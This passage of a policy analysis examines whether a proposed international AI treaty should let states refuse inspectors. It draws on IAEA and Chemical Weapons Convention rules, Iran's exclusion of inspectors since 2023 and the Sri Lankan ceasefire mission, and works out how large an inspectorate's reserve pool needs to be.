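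But refusing Canadians would not necessarily keep that evidence from other governments. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties register the serial numbers of their chips, where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. The treaty's technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The United States could therefore compare the register with its export records even if no American or Canadian had entered the building. For a party that fears this use of the data, the rules on sharing information matter more than the inspectors' nationality.

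### How existing treaties let a state refuse inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under agreements that follow a common model. To designate an inspector, its Director General proposes a person and gives the state their name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts, and can still object at any time afterwards. If it objects, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer them to the agency's Board of Governors "with a view to appropriate action". The IAEA's early rules on inspectors contain much the same procedure.

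The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* is stricter with the state. A state is deemed to have accepted an inspector unless it objects in writing within 30 days. It can object later, but the objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once it has received notice of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone on the team. The state must also accept enough inspectors to ensure that some are available and that they can rotate.

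| Rule | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Challenge inspections in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the state does not reply | The agency still needs its consent | The inspector is accepted after 30 days | Not stated |
| Reasons for an objection | Not required | Optional | Not required |
| Objection to an inspector already accepted | At any time | At any time, with effect after 30 days | Not stated |
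| Objection after notice of an inspection | Not ruled out | Not allowed | Not stated |
| Too many refusals | Director General can refer them to the Board | Director General must refer them to the Executive Council | Not stated |

Neither treaty gives states a separate right to refuse all inspectors of one nationality. But under both, a state learns each inspector's nationality and can object without giving reasons, so it can refuse every French inspector by objecting to each one individually. Neither treaty sets an automatic penalty for this.

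The nuclear model also handles information very differently from the AI draft. It forbids the agency to pass what it learns to any state, though specific information may go to the agency's Board and to staff who need it. Such a rule would give a party less reason to fear what an inspector's government might receive officially, but the party could still suspect the inspector of reporting home in secret.

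### Iran's refusals since 2023

On 16 September 2023 Iran used these rules to withdraw its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, having removed another shortly before. In the *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) said that the country had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. Those removed had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology", which can bring uranium to weapons grade. He condemned the decision as unprecedented but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

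Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) quotes an unnamed diplomat in Vienna as saying that Iran had removed all the French and German members of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons. If the diplomat was right, Iran had in effect refused two nationalities. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the Iranian foreign ministry's explanation is consistent with it. Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports that the ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Like the LTTE, Iran was holding inspectors responsible for their governments' policies, but it had a legal right to refuse them, which the LTTE did not.

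The Board of Governors took no action at its next meeting, in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. In June 2024, almost nine months after the refusal, the Board called on Iran to take the inspectors back. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the country's position "will remain as it is".

Iran then used the inspectors in its bargaining with the agency. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025) reports that when Grossi visited Tehran in November 2024, Iran tentatively agreed to consider four additional experienced inspectors. A week later the Board passed another resolution pressing Iran to resolve its outstanding safeguards issues. The agency formally proposed the four in December, and Iran rejected them within days, citing events around the Board's session.

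The agency nevertheless continued to inspect. That December, Iran agreed to more frequent and intensive checks at its Fordow enrichment plant, after greatly increasing production there. The agency could therefore still do demanding work without the inspectors it had lost, though perhaps not as well. By May 2025 it could no longer keep a continuous account of Iran's nuclear programme, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025). But Iran had been restricting access since 2018, when the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, so the loss of a few inspectors can explain only part of this.

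War did far more damage to inspections in Iran. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. According to the agency's November 2025 report, inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones.

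IAEA inspectors still had no access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites in November 2026, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. In the previous quarter, they had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The agency last knew of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and cannot say what has happened to it.

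Iran's stated objections are now about security and confidentiality. The Associated Press, in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), reported that Iran refused to discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. Iran also worried about the confidentiality of the agency's work after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Replacing the French and German inspectors with inspectors from other countries would not settle either complaint.

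### How large a reserve has to be

An inspectorate can protect itself against a nationality refusal by keeping more people available than it needs. Suppose it needs *R* inspectors, and a single refusal can remove a share *s* of its pool. If the pool has *N* people, *N*(1 − *s*) remain afterwards. To have *R* left, it therefore needs:

*N* = *R* / (1 − *s*)

In Sri Lanka, the LTTE removed 37 of 57 monitors at once, so *s* was 37/57, or about 65 per cent. The SLMM would have needed a pool of about 163 to still have 57 monitors after such a refusal. About 57 per cent of the AMM's first monitors came from the EU, and the AMM would have needed a pool of about 511 to keep all 218 of its posts filled if it had lost its EU monitors.

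| Share that one refusal can remove | Pool needed to keep 100 inspectors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 112 |
| 25% | 134 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 57% (as in the AMM) | 233 |
| 65% (as in the SLMM) | 286 |
| 80% | 500 |

The number of extra people needed rises slowly at first and then steeply as *s* increases. Reducing *s* therefore usually takes fewer extra people than recruiting more in the same proportions. The SLMM would have needed a pool of 163 if it had recruited its extra 106 monitors from the same countries in the same proportions, because 65 per cent of the reserve would also have been unacceptable to the LTTE. If it had recruited only from states outside the EU, it would have needed 37 extra monitors, for a pool of 94.

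To calculate *s*, the inspectorate has to count states that are likely to act together as one group. No single EU state supplied more than about 15 of the SLMM's 57 monitors, but one EU decision compromised all three EU contingents. For an AI treaty, the relevant group might be the states likely to adopt the same chip controls, whether or not they are formally allied.

Under a treaty with sites in many countries, an inspector whom one state refuses can still work elsewhere, as happens under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If China rejected a French inspector, for example, that inspector could swap assignments with one due to go to Brazil. A ceasefire mission like the SLMM, which worked in only one country, did not have this option.

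The formula treats the remaining inspectors as interchangeable with those who leave, but they rarely are. Iran removed inspectors who knew enrichment technology especially well, and most of the AMM's weapons specialists came from the EU. Inspectors who understand how advanced AI models are trained may be scarcer still. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and say that most frontier development happens in the United States and China.

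An inspectorate should work out its reserve separately for each skill. Suppose it has 100 inspectors, 30 of them from states that China might refuse. A pool of 143 with the same mix of nationalities would still leave it with 100 if China refused everyone from those states. But if only ten of the original 100 can review training code, and eight of those ten come from the states at risk, it would need 50 code reviewers in the same mix to be sure of keeping ten. A reserve based only on the total could leave it with enough people to count chips but very few who can review code.

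### Whether to allow a veto at all

The main argument for a veto is that states may refuse to sign a treaty that doesn't let them reject inspectors they suspect of spying. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. An AI company would have at least as much to lose from an inspector who could read its code and internal messages.

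A veto also gives a party an option short of leaving the treaty. Iran could remove inspectors it disliked and stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency kept inspecting its enrichment plants until the war in June 2025. If Iran had been forced to choose between accepting every inspector and leaving, it might have left in 2023.

The argument against a veto is that a party can use it to wear down the inspectorate in steps that are each too minor to bring a strong response. It can reject the best inspectors first, as Iran did, and offer to take some back when it wants a concession. The inspectorate may then hesitate to criticise that party for fear of losing more inspectors. Contributing states would also have to consider the effect on their inspectors before imposing sanctions, and some might come to resent this.

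When inspections weaken, other states rely more on their own intelligence. Chatham House argues that this leaves negotiators without agreed facts to start from. This would be especially awkward between the United States and China, since each would have good reason to doubt what the other's spies reported.

AI training also leaves little time to replace rejected inspectors. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need about a week for a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If the work divided evenly, 1,600 chips could reach the draft's absolute limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the same time. A large data centre could therefore complete several banned runs in a month without qualified inspectors, though cameras or later checks of the logs might still reveal them.

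On balance, a limited veto seems better than none. Both the nuclear and the chemical weapons treaties have one, and the United States and China seem very unlikely to open their laboratories with less protection than those treaties give. An AI treaty would still have to keep states from using the veto to avoid inspection.

### Limits on refusal

The most obvious limit is to let parties refuse only individual inspectors. This would have made the LTTE's demand plainly unlawful, and it would still let a party remove someone like Tellefsen after a particular mistake. But Iran appears to have refused two nationalities under rules that deal only with individuals. Requiring a party to give reasons would not help much, because it could accuse each inspector of spying, and neither side would want to publish its evidence. A numerical limit would be easier to enforce. For example, the treaty could let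 a party refuse at most a tenth of the pool in a year, and at most a third of the inspectors from any one state.

A delay before an objection takes effect gives the inspectorate time to find a replacement. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 30 days. Norway found about ten weeks too short in 2006, but it had to look for new contributing states. An inspectorate with a list of people the party has already accepted might need only a few days. A much longer delay would be hard to defend, since the party would have to keep admitting someone it suspects of spying to its laboratories. During the delay, the inspector could keep counting chips but lose access to code, much as Tamilselvan hinted that EU monitors might stay in Sri Lanka without making rulings.

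The ban on refusals after notice of an inspection solves the narrower problem of a party sending away half the team on the morning it arrives. An AI treaty would need this ban even more than the chemical weapons treaty does, because a company can stop a training run or delete files quickly. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but both parties also have to approve the team. If the inspected party could still argue about names at that stage, it might use up the 24 hours. Approving the lists should therefore count as approving everyone on them. The ban would not have stopped Iran in 2023, because its refusal was not aimed at a particular inspection.

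Compulsory replacement would deal with Iran's case more directly. At present the duty falls mostly on the agency, which has to propose alternatives that the state can also refuse. A stronger rule would keep a refused inspector in place until the state accepted a replacement with the same skills. A state that wanted to obstruct inspectors could still deny them visas or lock them out, just as the LTTE could withhold protection from monitors it had no right to remove. But the state would then be clearly in breach, which Iran was not when it withdrew its acceptance.

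Someone must also decide what happens after a breach. Referring it to a council of the parties would achieve little if the offender had a veto there, as the United States and China would in the draft. Requiring written approval for training runs would work better, because a party without an inspector would automatically be denied permission to train. Indonesia and GAM had a similar incentive to cooperate in 2005, when each stage of disarmament and troop withdrawal depended on the one before. But the approval requirement would work only if the inspected party wanted permission, so it would not deter one that was already training in secret.

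Reserve inspectors from unaligned states may not stay acceptable to both sides, though they look attractive in the calculation. The LTTE accepted SLMM monitors from three states in 2002 but rejected them by 2006. A country that is neutral about AI today might join chip controls in two years, or come to depend on Chinese or American data centres. Reserves should therefore come from several groups of states that are unlikely to change sides together. The inspectorate would also have to train them well before they were needed, and governments may not want to pay for inspectors who are mostly on standby.

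Technology could reduce the number of inspectors needed, and the reserve would shrink in proportion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that special-purpose hardware in data centres could make some agreements verifiable within a few years. But someone has to build, install and check these devices, and a party that distrusts American inspectors is unlikely to trust sealed American devices.

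### Where the comparison fails

When the LTTE refused Swedish monitors, Sweden could not respond in kind, because the rebel group had no monitors abroad to refuse. If China refused American inspectors under an AI treaty, the United States could refuse Chinese ones the next day. The threat of retaliation should discourage casual refusals, but retaliation could also turn one refusal into the collapse of the whole inspection system. Neither the LTTE nor GAM could have caused a collapse that way. Great powers also have satellites and intelligence services to fall back on, so they may care less than small parties would about losing inspectors.

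An even larger difference is that AI inspectors could see trade secrets. The monitors in Sri Lanka and Aceh learned sensitive things, such as where fighters were and who commanded them, but not designs worth billions of dollars. The LTTE said it feared biased rulings, whereas a party to an AI treaty would probably fear theft more, and a fair inspector can still steal. Choosing inspectors from neutral countries offers limited protection, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit a Swiss inspector as well as an American one. Searching people as they leave and banning them from removing data or storage devices, as Scher and colleagues propose, may do more to prevent theft.

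Bias may matter less in a data centre than it did in a ceasefire. When a teenager disappeared in Batticaloa, a monitor had to decide whom to believe. But two inspectors from hostile countries who count the same chips should get the same number, and if they don't, they can recount together. The LTTE's argument would be stronger for tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether a researcher's project is a harmless improvement or a banned step towards superintelligence.
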